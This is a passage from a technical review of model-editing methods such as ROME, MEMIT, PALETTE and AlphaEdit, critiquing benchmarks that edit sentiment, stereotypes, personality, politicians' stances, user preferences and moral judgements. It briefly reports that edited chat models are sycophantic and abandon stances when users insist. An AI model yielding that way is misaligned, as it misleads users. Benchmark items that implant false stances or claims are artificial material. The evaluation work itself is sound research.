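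Mao and colleagues attribute this to how the methods work. MEND and SERAC learn by adjusting token probabilities, which make up the likelihood score. In-context editing leads the model to express the trait in wording that need not resemble anything GPT-4 wrote. After an edit toward neuroticism, for example, one model answered a question about Justin Bieber by saying that his music may sound a bit down and that many people are more successful than he is. The answer fits the requested trait, but the likelihood score doesn't reflect this because it measures only the probability of prepared opinions.

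GPT-4's ratings against lists of adjectives put the methods in the same order as the classifier did, with in-context editing far ahead of MEND.

In-context editing worked best for agreeableness and worst for extraversion, which is a little surprising because the unedited models mostly sounded extraverted or neurotic and seldom agreeable. The results also depended on the model. On GPT-J, which is older and has no chat training, none of the three methods that produced usable text scored above 39.25%, so even in-context editing was only a few points better than ignoring the request.

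This weakens the case against ROME. Its ConvSent score of 45.79 is almost identical to the 45.75 that in-context editing received on PersonalityEdit, where it produced the right trait in 72% of answers. The match is a coincidence, since the two benchmarks use different prepared texts, but a score in the mid-40s is compatible with success and, as MEND shows, equally compatible with failure. To find out which it is for ROME, someone would have to classify what a ROME-edited model writes about each topic. Until then, the result of Zhang and colleagues is best read as an absence of evidence that ROME and MEMIT can change sentiment.

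### Newer models and thousands of edits

More recent ConvSent figures look better for MEMIT, and better still for a successor, AlphaEdit. This locate-and-edit method projects each weight change into the null space of the knowledge it should preserve, so the change multiplied by the old keys gives zero. The edited matrix should therefore return the same values as before for those keys, even after many edits. This seems to help a great deal with factual edits. In *EvoEdit*'s (2025) tests on GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit scored 99.50% on the edited questions, compared with 94.70% for MEMIT and 54.60% for ROME.

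*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* reports the following ConvSent success rates, in percent, for three newer models. It has no ConvSent result for ROME.

| Model | Method | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | MEMIT | 58.72 | 43.06 |
| | AlphaEdit | 76.13 | 53.11 |
| Falcon3-10B | MEMIT | 61.48 | 47.36 |
| | AlphaEdit | 78.07 | 70.70 |
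| Qwen3-14B ("projected") | MEMIT | 61.90 | 47.08 |
| | AlphaEdit | 78.90 | 63.05 |

The Qwen3-14B figures may be estimates rather than measurements. The paper introduces them as the results of further experiments, but then calls them "projected" success rates without explaining the word or describing any method of extrapolation. Of the 30 values in the Qwen3-14B table, 17 also end in 0 or 5, where chance would predict about 6. In the results for the other two models, 12 of 70 do, which is close to chance. Estimates tend to be rounder than measurements, so the pattern is consistent with estimation but doesn't prove it. The Llama3-8B and Falcon3-10B figures aren't labelled "projected" and are safer to rely on.

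It is also unclear what the percentages measure. The paper generally defines edit success as the share of edits for which the target is the model's top prediction, and it gives no separate definition for sentiment, where many different answers would be acceptable. The baseline is unclear too. If the test were whether an answer was positive or negative, an unedited model should score around 50% on a balanced set of requests. But IKE, the in-context method that did well on PersonalityEdit, scored only 41% on both Llama3-8B and Falcon3-10B after 1,000 edits and less than 30% after 10,000. MEMIT's 58.72% therefore can't be compared with the 44.75% that Zhang and colleagues found, and the difference doesn't show that MEMIT has become better at sentiment.

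The requests may also differ in form. In the paper's one worked example of a sentiment edit, the request is the sentence "Adolf Hitler was a saint", which splits into a subject and an object. If MEMIT received requests in this form, its task was much closer to a factual edit than the original ConvSent task is, in which each request gives only a topic and the word "positive" or "negative".

Comparisons within the table are more reliable. After 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit scored about 17 points higher than MEMIT in both Llama3-8B and Falcon3-10B. By the 10,000th edit, MEMIT had lost 14 to 16 points, and AlphaEdit had lost 7 points in one model and 23 in the other. Protecting old knowledge therefore seems to help with sentiment, as it does with facts, but it doesn't stop thousands of edits from interfering with one another. After 1,000 edits, both methods already scored lower on sentiment than on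 the factual statements of CounterFact in the same paper.

### Stereotypes as edit targets

A stereotype is another kind of attitude toward a named subject, and ROME and MEMIT have been tested on stereotypes with proper target sentences. In *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) took sentence pairs from the StereoSet dataset. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype, and the other is nearly the same but less biased. They kept only the pairs for which the model assigned the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. For LLaMA-2-7B, this left 929 pairs to edit, most of them about race or professions.

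They turned each unbiased sentence into an edit request by splitting it after the first mention of the subject. In a sentence about a nurse, everything up to and including "nurse" is the prompt, and the rest is the target. The targets average about 10 tokens, whereas those in factual edits are usually one or two. *CounterMoral* (2026) similarly has ROME compute its update for moral judgements at the last token of the phrase describing the action.

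An edit succeeds if the unbiased sentence becomes more probable than the stereotyped one. With one edit at a time, ROME succeeded on 95.80% of the pairs and MEMIT on 94.19%, and more than 97% of predictions on unrelated factual prompts stayed the same. So both methods can make a model prefer a whole sentence that expresses an attitude, even when the target is ten tokens long.

Yan and colleagues then tested whether the change extended beyond that sentence, using three paraphrases of each sentence in the pair:

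- The edited sentence beat all the paraphrases of the stereotype in 94.62% of cases for ROME and 88.16% for MEMIT.
- The paraphrases of the edited sentence beat all the paraphrases of the stereotype in only 4.95% of cases for ROME and 3.12% for MEMIT.

The second test is strict because the model must rank all three unbiased paraphrases above all three biased ones. A random ordering of the six sentences would pass 5% of the time, so the low scores don't prove that the edited models still favoured the stereotype. The figure was 0.00% before the edits, so they had some effect. But the scores show no reliable preference for the unbiased idea when it is reworded. No other method did much better, and the highest score was MEND's 6.24%.

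This may also explain why ROME does so well on reworded factual questions but much less well here. When someone rewords a question about a capital city, the right answer is still "Marseille", the one word that the edit made probable. But a model with a favorable attitude toward nurses should be able to express it in many different sentences, and an edit that raises the probability of one of them leaves the others largely unchanged.

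Yan and colleagues also made the edits one after another in the same model. After several hundred edits, the success rate on pairs they had already edited fell to about 40% for every method except SERAC. The model also began to prefer the unbiased sentence in some pairs they had not edited yet, and edits about one type of bias, such as race, had some effect on another, such as professions. They interpret this as generalisation, which would be encouraging for anyone who wants to edit attitudes.

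The success rate on unedited pairs may instead have risen because the edits made the model's preferences more random. The test used only pairs on which the model had preferred the stereotype, so the rate started at zero and any added randomness would have raised it, whether or not the model had become less biased. The edits had disturbed the model by then, since its predictions on unrelated factual prompts changed markedly after more than 32 edits with ROME or MEMIT. A fairer test would also include pairs on which the model already preferred the unbiased sentence, and check whether those preferences survived.

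## Can editing what a model says about "I" change its personality?

Edits against stereotypes seldom carried over to a reworded version of the same idea. PALETTE, a method that Hwang and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, works only if edits carry over much further. They edit 12 statements that a model makes about itself, such as "I usually feel more persuaded by factual arguments", and then check whether the trait appears in replies to people who never asked what the model is like. They also compare r-ROME with MEMIT.

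*Personality Editing for Language Models through Relevant Knowledge Editing* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier form of the method, which covered only Thinking and Feeling. The 2025 version is still useful because it lists the edit requests for both traits and tests three sizes of the same model.

Both versions rest on the hypothesis that editing a model's self-descriptions also changes its behaviour. A person's questionnaire answers are evidence of their traits, but altering the answers wouldn't make the person more logical. A language model might be different if its self-descriptions and ordinary replies depend on the same internal features. This can be tested by checking whether the edit also changes the model's ordinary replies.

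### The edit requests

Each of the four MBTI dimensions (Extraversion–Introversion, Sensing–Intuition, Thinking–Feeling and Judging–Perceiving) has two poles, which makes eight possible targets. Hwang and colleagues write a separate set of requests for each pole, in the style of the questionnaire's items.

The new objects in the 2025 version's Thinking requests are single words such as "factual", "numbers", "data", "logic" and "realistic". Another is "cold", the first word of the option "cold objectivity". The subject is always "I", "me" or "my".

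The Feeling requests are less consistent. Only six of the 12 use "I" or "me" as the subject. Of the other six, five use a phrase from the question that stands for the rejected option, such as "scientific approach" or "logical implications", and one uses "My primary filter". Tying the word "emotional" to the phrase "scientific approach" is hardly a statement about the self, and it's unlikely to affect the model's reply when someone mentions a good day at work.

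Hwang and colleagues set each new object to the opposite of the model's original answer. Some questions appear in both the Thinking and Feeling lists with the options in reverse order. One asks whether stark facts or the feelings of others shape your life more. The Thinking list puts facts first, and the edit changes the answer to "facts". The Feeling list puts feelings first, and the edit changes the answer to "feelings". If both edits reversed the original answer, then, oddly, the unedited model chose feelings when facts came first and facts when feelings came first. Questions about giving advice and about making decisions show the same reversal.

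If a model changes its answer to a question about itself when the options are swapped, it has no stable self-description on that question. A factual edit replaces an answer the model reliably produces, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is". In this case, the edit may have no stable answer to replace, so it would have to create one.

### Twelve updates to one matrix

ROME inserts one fact at a time, so 12 requests take 12 updates to the same matrix, each computed on the model as already changed by the previous ones. This order follows from how ROME works, since the 2025 version describes only a single rank-one update. MEMIT can process all 12 requests as a batch. Twelve edits is a small number for sequential editing. Yan and colleagues saw marked changes in unrelated factual predictions only after more than 32 edits.

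Hwang and colleagues edited layer 15 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used 20 gradient steps to search for each value vector. Two other settings differ from the ROME procedure that Meng and colleagues described.

- **Token.** The key comes from the first token of the subject instead of the last. This makes no difference for "I", but for "scientific approach" it means that the edit takes effect at "scientific", before the model has read the whole phrase.
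- **Covariance.** The settings switch off the adjustment that uses C, the covariance of ordinary keys. The update then reduces to (v∗ − Wk∗)k∗ᵀ / (k∗ᵀk∗).

The missing covariance could matter a great deal because, without it, nothing protects common keys from side effects. "I" is one of the most frequent words in conversation, so its keys should overlap with much of what a chatbot reads and writes.

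Such side effects are a failure of locality in a factual edit, but a personality edit is supposed to change replies in general, so they may be part of why PALETTE works. This can't be determined from the trait scores alone, but repeating the edits with the covariance adjustment switched on would show how much of the effect depends on leaving it off.

### From replies to scores

The test material comes from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about situations involving 32 positive and negative emotions. The model is given one remark from a speaker and must reply in 100 to 120 words. In the 2025 version's published example, the speaker has had a good day at work and is now watching television.

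The unedited model replies with congratulations, a comment that watching television sounds relaxing, and a wish for a pleasant evening. After the Thinking edits, the reply begins "You have an interesting perspective" and ends with a question about what shows the speaker usually watches. After the Feeling edits, it begins "Feeling great!" and ends with an emoji.

Hwang and colleagues describe the Thinking reply as more curious and the Feeling reply as more cheerful. The replies do differ, but the Thinking reply contains little or no reasoning and mainly sounds less warm. "Feeling great!" may just echo "feelings", which is the new object in three of the 12 Feeling requests. All three replies, as printed, are under 40 words, which suggests that this small model follows instructions rather loosely.

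GPT-4o then reads each remark with its reply and divides 100% between the two poles. The 2025 version reports the average percentage for each pole and a "trait tendency", which appears to be the share of replies in which the target pole received the larger percentage. For unedited Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average for Thinking was 42.6% and the trait tendency was 0.342.

The scores in the 2026 version look more like trait tendencies. Unedited Qwen's Thinking score in that version is 0.365, closer to 0.342 than to 42.6%. Trait tendencies would also explain why the Extraversion and Introversion scores don't add up to 1, since a reply that GPT-4o split evenly between the two would count for neither.

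If the score is the share of replies that leaned toward Thinking, a score of 0.620 means that 62% of them did, and a reply judged 51% Thinking counts as much as one judged 95%. If the score is instead an average percentage, the typical reply was somewhat more Thinking than Feeling. Either way, 0.620 is not the edit's success rate, because the score was already 0.365 before any edit.

The judge's instructions also overlap with the edits. In the 2025 version, the instructions describe Thinking types as people who care most about how effective their advice is, and one of the edits makes the model output exactly this description of itself. The overlap probably has little effect on replies about television, but it means the edits and the scoring are based on the same particular idea of Thinking.

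### r-ROME against MEMIT

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, r-ROME raised the Thinking score from 0.365 to 0.620, and MEMIT raised it to 0.450. Both results are unusually good. The next table gives the average gain across all eight poles, calculated from the scores that Hwang and colleagues published in 2026. The last column shows the gain from asking for the trait in the prompt, without editing the model.

| Model | r-ROME | MEMIT | Instruction |
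|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.115 | 0.017 | 0.106 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.054 | 0.020 | 0.221 |

The Thinking gain of 0.255 is more than twice r-ROME's average gain on Qwen, and the average over the other seven poles is only about 0.095. MEMIT's average depends on Thinking even more, falling to less than 0.01 without it. The Sensing edits moved the model the wrong way, from 0.580 to 0.521.

Some of these changes are too small to interpret. Suppose each score is a share of 200 replies, which would fit the many published values that are multiples of 0.005. The difference between two scores would then have a standard error of about 0.05. The Thinking gain with r-ROME is five times the standard error and is very unlikely to be chance. MEMIT's decline on Sensing is only slightly larger than one standard error. The change in Mistral's Extraversion score, from 0.476 to 0.485, can't be distinguished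 from no change.

MEMIT changes several layers and r-ROME only one, so MEMIT's weakness is surprising if a trait is spread through the network. But the methods differ in other ways too. r-ROME imposes each new value exactly, while MEMIT only approximates it, which is harder when many requests share a subject, as they do here. Their settings also differ, and a poor choice of layers or of the weight on old knowledge could make MEMIT look worse than it is. Any single explanation of its results is therefore a conjecture. A test would have to change one factor at a time, for example by running r-ROME's exact constraint across several layers or MEMIT's softer one in a single layer.

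### Editing against asking

The easiest way to change a chatbot's manner is to give it an instruction. In the 2025 version, the instruction for the Thinking trait is to give clear answers that rely on logic, objectivity and efficiency, and not to mention the trait. On average, editing with r-ROME worked about as well as an instruction on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only a quarter as well on Mistral-7B.

Mistral and Qwen differ in more than size, so this comparison can't show why the advantage disappeared. The 2025 version makes a cleaner comparison among three models from the Qwen2.5 family. The figures are the average percentage that GPT-4o assigned to the target pole.

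| Target | Parameters | Unedited | PALETTE | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1.5 billion | 42.6 | 57.2 | 41.6 | 63.8 |
| | 3 billion | 39.4 | 47.6 | 50.7 | 63.0 |
| | 7 billion | 34.5 | 46.6 | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| Feeling | 1.5 billion | 57.4 | 71.0 | 73.4 | 76.4 |
| | 3 billion | 60.6 | 63.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| | 7 billion | 65.5 | 65.9 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Instructing the model worked better than editing it in five of the six cases. The exception was the smallest model, which became slightly less Thinking when asked to be more Thinking. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the model's strong bias toward Feeling. But the larger models were even more biased toward Feeling and responded well to the same instruction, so the smallest model's limited ability to follow instructions seems a better explanation.

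Hwang and colleagues conclude that PALETTE shifts personality reliably regardless of model size. Their table supports this for Thinking, where the edits added 14.6, 8.2 and 12.1 points. For Feeling, the gain shrank from 13.5 points to 3.3 and then to 0.4 as model size increased. In a direct comparison of replies from the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o judged the Feeling-edited reply better at showing the trait only 44.5% of the time. The larger models had less room to gain because they already leaned toward Feeling, but the instruction still added 13 points to the largest. The Feeling requests that use subjects such as "scientific approach" may be part of the problem.

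Combining the edits with an instruction helped most where the instruction alone had failed, and their effects didn't simply add up. For Thinking, adding the edits to an instruction gained 22 points on the smallest model, 12 on the middle one and fewer than 3 on the largest. For Feeling, the combination was 3 points better than the instruction alone on the smallest model, about 6 points worse on the middle one and practically the same on the largest.

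The comparison is a little unfair to editing. The instruction for Feeling asks for replies that are "Empathetic, Harmonious, Compassionate, Warm, and Subjective", and the judge's definition of Feeling uses the same five adjectives in the same order. A model given the instruction therefore has the judge's criteria, while the edits contain much less of them.

The 2025 version tested in-context editing (IKE) with statements about the model's own preferences, and the results were stranger. On the smallest model, IKE had no effect on Thinking. Examples meant to raise the percentage for Feeling instead lowered it from 57.4% to 38.4%.

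IKE was the best editor in the experiments by Mao and colleagues, but their model was larger and their questions asked for an opinion on the edited topic. In the comparison with PALETTE, IKE's examples contain answers to questionnaire items, and the model has to infer that it should also reply differently to someone's news. PALETTE's advantage over IKE therefore holds for one small model and one way of writing the examples, and doesn't show that changing weights works better than in-context editing in general.

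The other argument for PALETTE, which Hwang and colleagues emphasise, is that it needs only 12 samples, while fine-tuning can need a large training set. Someone still has to write a set of requests for every trait and check how the model answers before the edit. Hwang and colleagues also acknowledge in the 2025 version that editing takes more computation than prompting. However, an edit takes up no space in the prompt and still applies when users supply their own prompts.

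### A new trait or a damaged model?

Edits can make a model less warm by making its manner more logical or by harming its ability to respond to people. Either change would raise its Thinking score.

Each set of edits moved Qwen2.5-1.5B toward its own target, by 14.6 points for Thinking and 13.5 for Feeling. If every set simply made the model colder, the Feeling edits would also have moved it toward Thinking. So the content of the edits matters, at least on this model. The evidence is weaker for the 7-billion-parameter model, where only the Thinking edits had a visible effect.

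This check doesn't distinguish a change of personality from a change of vocabulary. Twelve edits toward words such as "data", "logic" and "facts" could make those words more likely in any reply, and GPT-4o might rate those replies as more Thinking. The Feeling edits could do the same with "feelings" and "emotional". The score would then move in the intended direction for both sets, even if the model still weighed logic against sympathy as it did before.

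Two control edits, neither of which is in the 2025 version, would help to separate these explanations. One would keep the subject "I" but use new objects unrelated to personality, such as colours or foods, to show how much disturbing the model's representation of "I" changes the score. The other would keep the words "data" and "logic" but attach them to an unrelated subject, such as a company. If this second control raised the Thinking score as much as PALETTE does, the increase would not depend on the reference to "I".

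Human readers noticed the difference. For the 2025 version, three paid judges compared pairs of replies from the edited and unedited Qwen2.5-1.5B and chose the one that better showed the target trait. They chose the edited model's reply in 76% of comparisons for Thinking and 64% for Feeling, while GPT-4o chose it in 63% and 67.5%. When both models were also given the Feeling instruction, GPT-4o chose the edited model's reply in 53% of comparisons, and the human judges chose it in 46%, slightly favouring the unedited model.

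The judges often disagreed. Their average Cohen's kappa, the two-person counterpart of Fleiss' kappa, was 0.406, and one pair's was only 0.29. Agreement was higher in the 2026 evaluation. The modest kappa is understandable, given how little the published replies differ. It suggests that PALETTE's effect is real on the smallest model but often too slight for readers to agree on in a single reply.

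### Why a neutral model can look robust

Hwang and colleagues also claim that PALETTE makes personality control more stable and better balanced. Their measure of robustness is

robustness = 1 / |p − 0.5|

where p is the trait score. The score therefore rises as p approaches 0.5 and has no upper limit. A model with p = 0.9 scores 2.5, and one with p = 0.51 scores 100.

Treating scores closer to neutral as more robust makes sense if the aim is to remove a bias, because an unbiased model should lean toward neither pole. It makes much less sense if the aim is to give the model a lasting trait. For example, r-ROME's Thinking score of 0.620 on Qwen would give a robustness of about 8, while MEMIT's 0.450 would give 20, even though MEMIT's edit was much weaker and left the model on the wrong side of neutral. A model that gave bland replies to everything could score higher than both.

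An edit can make a model both more balanced and stronger in the target trait only while it moves the model toward the middle. Unedited Qwen leans toward Feeling, so an edit toward Thinking can at first do both, while a successful edit toward Feeling makes the model less balanced.

One could instead measure whether a trait lasts by recording how much of the gain remains when conditions change. If Thinking rose from 0.365 to 0.620 after the edits and fell to 0.500 when a user asked for sympathy, about 53% of the gain would remain. Unlike 1/|p − 0.5|, this figure would fall if the model drifted back toward its original behavior.

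### The MBTI as a measure

Many personality psychologists prefer the Big Five to the MBTI, partly because the MBTI sorts people into types although most people score near the middle of its scales. Someone close to the dividing line can test as a Thinking type one month and a Feeling type the next after changing only a few answers. The MBTI also has no scale for neuroticism, so it can't show whether an edit has made a model more anxious.

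Not all of these criticisms apply to PALETTE. Hwang and colleagues use the questionnaire as a source of edit requests, and GPT-4o scores the replies. The scores are percentage splits, which at least allow for intermediate cases. But studies of the MBTI's reliability for people, whether favourable or not, can't establish how reliably GPT-4o rates a chatbot.

The choice of test material matters more. Remarks about grief, pride or a good day at work suit Thinking–Feeling well, because the replies readily show whether a model responds with sympathy or analysis. They are a poor test of Sensing–Intuition (preferring concrete details or patterns and possibilities) and Judging–Perceiving (preferring to plan or to keep options open). A reply to someone whose dog has died may contain almost no evidence about either. GPT-4o must still divide 100% between the two poles of each dimension, so it may rely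 on tone or guess.

A change in a model's Thinking–Feeling score can be hard to interpret because the scale overlaps with agreeableness in the Big Five. Rating logical analysis and warmth separately would show which of them changed. A model with a stronger Thinking trait should also rely more on argument when it recommends a job offer or settles a disagreement between flatmates, which can't be tested with emotional remarks alone.

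## Can they reverse a stance or a preference, and how far does the change reach?

A politician's stance is an easier target for ROME than a personality trait, because the edit replaces one recorded answer with one requested answer. Cao and colleagues' FOE benchmark (ACL, July 2026) uses such stances to compare ROME with seven other methods. ROME almost always makes a model report the new stance when the model has to answer immediately, but it does much worse when the model has to give its reasons first.

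### How FOE tests an edit

The 2,178 stances cover 19 kinds of issue, and each of the 261 public figures has between 2 and 15 of them. Cao and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, one stance at a time. They did not test changing several of a politician's stances together, which they expect to be harder.

Suppose an edit should make the model report that Kamala Harris opposes higher taxes on the wealthy, although her record shows that she supports them. The first test repeats the edited question. Six others approach the same stance differently:

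- **Paraphrase:** how she feels about raising taxes on affluent people.
- **Affirmation:** whether she opposes the policy, so that "yes" fits the edit.
- **Negation:** whether she supports it, so that "no" fits the edit.
- **Multiple choice:** oppose, support or neutral, with only a letter as the answer.
- **Reasoned multiple choice:** the same options, but the model must first briefly analyse the evidence.
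- **Challenge:** a remark that her support for the tax is well documented, followed by a question about why the model suggests otherwise.

GPT-4.1 scores the free-text answers on FOE's scale from 0 to 2, where only a stance with consistent, sourced evidence gets a 2. An answer gets a 1 if it gives the stance alone, the stance with unsourced evidence, or the stance followed by evidence against it. Reasoned multiple choice is stricter, since the model must choose the target option and its analysis must support that choice.

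On unedited stances, Llama averaged about 1.7 and Mistral about 1.4, so those figures are more realistic ceilings than 2.

### New stance, old evidence

The table lists Llama's result first and Mistral's second. The direct question and challenge columns use the 0–2 score, and the other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Direct question | Multiple choice | Reasoned multiple choice | Challenge |
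|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 7.39 | 1.70 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| ROME | 0.99 / 1.30 | 94.53 / 86.00 | 32.97 / 46.37 | 0.91 / 0.98 |
| FT-M | 1.00 / 1.09 | 81.68 / 68.18 | 9.14 / 20.89 | 0.48 / 0.66 |
| LoRA | 1.00 / 1.09 | 60.58 / 45.19 | 0.96 / 23.72 | 0.86 / 0.68 |
| AdaLoRA | 1.00 / 1.03 | 57.37 / 47.76 | 3.53 / 20.19 | 0.89 / 0.73 |
| DPO | 0.75 / 0.45 | 46.47 / 45.83 | 28.21 / 6.09 | 0.53 / 0.23 |
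| ActAdd | 0.26 / 0.25 | 16.99 / 14.42 | 10.58 / 6.09 | 0.07 / 0.11 |
| CAA | 0.25 / 0.08 | 52.24 / 37.82 | 14.10 / 12.80 | 0.07 / 0.03 |
| BiPO | 0.54 / 0.09 | 7.37 / 11.22 | 13.14 / 1.60 | 0.13 / 0.04 |

FT-M, LoRA, AdaLoRA and DPO are forms of fine-tuning. LoRA and AdaLoRA train small added matrices, and DPO trains the model to prefer the new stance to the old one. The last three methods listed are forms of activation steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs.

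ROME has the best score in every column on both models, except that three fine-tuning methods beat it by 0.01 on the direct question with Llama. Its lead is large on multiple choice and on reasoned multiple choice with Mistral. The comparison may be slightly uneven, because Cao and colleagues seem to have run the methods other than ROME and FT-M on only 312 of the stances. Nearly all the percentages for those methods are multiples of 1/312. A sample of that size has a standard error of less than three percentage points, which is too small to affect ROME's lead on multiple choice.

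Activation steering mostly failed. Cao and colleagues suggest that one pair of statements, the old stance and the new one, isn't enough to find a reliable steering direction. CAA in particular normally averages over many pairs to reduce noise, so these results don't show how well steering would work with more examples.

Cao and colleagues say the editing methods change opinions only superficially, but their results support this better for Llama than for Mistral. On Llama, ROME scores 0.99, far below the 1.7 that the unedited model averages on genuine stances. On Mistral, it scores 1.30, close to the usual 1.4. Since no answer can score above 2, an average of 1.30 also means that at least 30% of the edited answers came with consistent, sourced evidence.

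An edit can score 1 even if the model goes on to contradict the new stance. In one example, Llama and Mistral were edited to report that Harris supports an "Absolute right to gun ownership". When asked for her position, edited Llama stated the new stance in one sentence and stopped. Edited Mistral also stated it, but then called it "a bit misleading", said that she advocates gun control, and cited a Senate bill to ban assault weapons that she had supposedly co-authored in 2016, the year before she entered the Senate. Both answers count as successes because the test checks only for the new stance.

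This problem is much more visible in reasoned multiple choice, where the models had to analyse the evidence before choosing. ROME's success rate fell from 94.53% to 32.97% on Llama and from 86.00% to 46.37% on Mistral. The rates for FT-M and LoRA fell even more steeply, and LoRA's was under 1% on Llama.

This is probably because the edit makes the target words more probable, but not any evidence for them. If the model has to give evidence first, it will probably describe speeches and votes that fit the old stance, and then base its choice partly on what it has just written.

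However, the size of the fall doesn't show how often the models returned to the old stance, because an answer also fails if the model chooses the new stance after an analysis that contradicts it or has no source. Cao and colleagues don't separate these cases, though they would look very different to a user who reads only the final letter.

### Rewording and challenge

ROME scored almost the same on paraphrases as on the direct question, at 1.04 with Llama and 1.29 with Mistral. This is much better than Yan and colleagues found for stereotypes, although their test was stricter. FOE's paraphrases keep the politician's name, so the model still computes a similar key when it reaches the subject, and the new stance still fits in one short sentence.

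On Llama, ROME did worse when the edit called for disagreeing with the question (0.79) than when it called for agreeing (0.98). The gap was smaller on Mistral, at 1.18 and 1.26. A general tendency to answer "yes" could produce this difference, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the edit depends on the form of the question.

When a user challenged the new stance, ROME scored 0.91 on Llama and 0.98 on Mistral, so the edited models often held to the stance through one challenge, though usually without good evidence for it. On Llama, FT-M scored about the same as ROME when the question was asked directly, but only about half as high when the user challenged the stance.

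Cao and colleagues also show that a further step can make the evidence consistent with the new stance. This step raises ROME's score on the direct question to 1.64 for Llama and 1.76 for Mistral. Even then, the stance weakened with each challenge. In conversations based on 200 test examples, Llama's average fell from 1.71 on the opening question to 0.65 after one challenge and to 0.0 after a second. Mistral's fell from 1.84 to 1.09 and then to 0.57.

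Cao and colleagues offer two explanations. The edit uses a single question and answer, so it doesn't cover a longer argument. Chat models are also sycophantic, meaning they tend to give way when a user insists.

The second explanation could account for much of the decline, because an unedited model might also abandon a true stance if a user kept challenging it. Testing this would require repeating the conversations with unedited models and false challenges. If their scores fell almost as quickly, the decline would reflect how chat models handle disagreement more than the weakness of the edit. The challenges in FOE are also true, since they describe the politician's real record, so a model that accepts them is returning to the correct answer.

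### Can a model remember one user's preference?

A user's preference, like a politician's stance, can often be written as one short answer. But the preference is useful only if the model applies it to requests that don't mention it. Someone who loves ice cream would like the model to take that into account when they ask "What should I have for dessert tonight?", without having to explain their tastes first.

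Huang, Cui and colleagues built a dataset called UPQA (User Preference Question Answering) to test this. They started from more than 1,000 self-descriptions in a collection of synthetic conversations, such as "My favorite food is ice cream." Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote four questions for each. For the ice cream example, they are:

- a direct question, "What's my food preference?"
- a paraphrase, "What kind of food do I like best?"
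- an implicit question, the one about tonight's dessert
- a request for product recommendations that suit the user's food preference

An answer counts as a success if it contains the target, here ice cream. A program first looks for matching text, and Claude Sonnet 4 then judges the answers that don't match exactly. Nobody checked the scores by hand.

The table gives ROME's accuracy, in percent, on a balanced sample of 100 preferences, with FT-M and LoRA for comparison.

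| Model | Method | Direct | Paraphrase | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 98.00 | 26.00 | 4.00 |
| | FT-M | 100.00 | 99.67 | 95.00 |
| | LoRA | 100.00 | 99.00 | 89.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | ROME | 100.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| | FT-M | 100.00 | 96.00 | 95.00 |
| | LoRA | 100.00 | 82.67 | 54.33 |
| OLMo-2-7B | ROME | 100.00 | 7.33 | 3.00 |
| | FT-M | 100.00 | 94.00 | 65.00 |
| | LoRA | 100.00 | 43.00 | 21.00 |
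| DeepSeek-7B | ROME | 100.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | FT-M | 100.00 | 100.00 | 80.00 |
| | LoRA | 100.00 | 78.00 | 40.00 |

ROME stored all or nearly all of the preferences, but the models could rarely use them when the question changed. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 100% on the original questions to 1% on paraphrases. Llama did better on paraphrases, at 26%, but still failed on nearly all the implicit questions. Huang, Cui and colleagues likewise conclude that ROME is effective for direct questions but fails to generalise.

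FT-M reached much further and was also faster, averaging 0.22 seconds per edit compared with 2.03 for ROME. But its very high success on implicit questions may not mean that the model learned a preference, because a model that answers "ice cream" whenever users ask about themselves would also pass all three tests. Asking the same model about the user's job or pets would show whether it had learned only that reply.

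The comparison with prompting is less clear. Huang, Cui and colleagues also tried putting the preference in the prompt instead of editing the model. This worked for 74% of direct questions on Llama but only 3% of implicit ones. It seems unlikely that a model asked for a dessert would so rarely suggest ice cream when the prompt says the user loves it.

GRACE's scores suggest another explanation. This editor stores replacement outputs for particular inputs and leaves the original weights alone. It had almost no effect on paraphrases, so it probably doesn't change the model's answers to implicit questions either. Its implicit scores on the four models were 1%, 3%, 3.33% and 5%, compared with 1%, 3%, 3% and 5% for prompting, and ROME's were similar. All three methods may therefore be scoring no better than an unedited model would by chance, and the prompting runs on implicit questions may not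 have included the preference in the prompt. Until someone settles this, the results are weak evidence that editing beats prompting on implicit questions.

### Why ROME beats fine-tuning on stances and loses on preferences

ROME did better than FT-M on politicians' stances but far worse on users' preferences. Differences in models and scoring may contribute, but the wording of the questions seems more important. Every paraphrase in FOE names the politician, whereas the paraphrases in UPQA leave out the editing subject, which is a category such as "hobby" or "food preference". In one published example, the subject is "hobby" and the target is cycling, but the reworded question is "What do I enjoy doing in my free time?" Without the word "hobby", the question may contain no key that resembles the edited one.

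*CounterMoral* tests this more directly because it rewords the subject and the rest of the prompt separately. Its 1,200 edits change moral judgements of specific actions. One, for example, changes what cheating on an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". GPT-4 wrote both the actions, which are the subjects of the prompts, and the judgements. For each edit to GPT-2 XL, ten prompts reword the action and ten others reword only the verb between the action and the judgement.

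| Method | Edited prompt | Verb reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| FT-L | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

ROME succeeded on 79% of prompts that kept the action's wording and 27% of those that didn't. The gap was at least 46 points in each of the benchmark's four ethical frameworks (deontology, care ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism). *CounterMoral* attributes the gap to ROME's dependence on the subject, which is missing from prompts that reword the action. The other methods' results support this, since none of them has a gap of the same kind, and IKE does better when the action is reworded than when the verb is.

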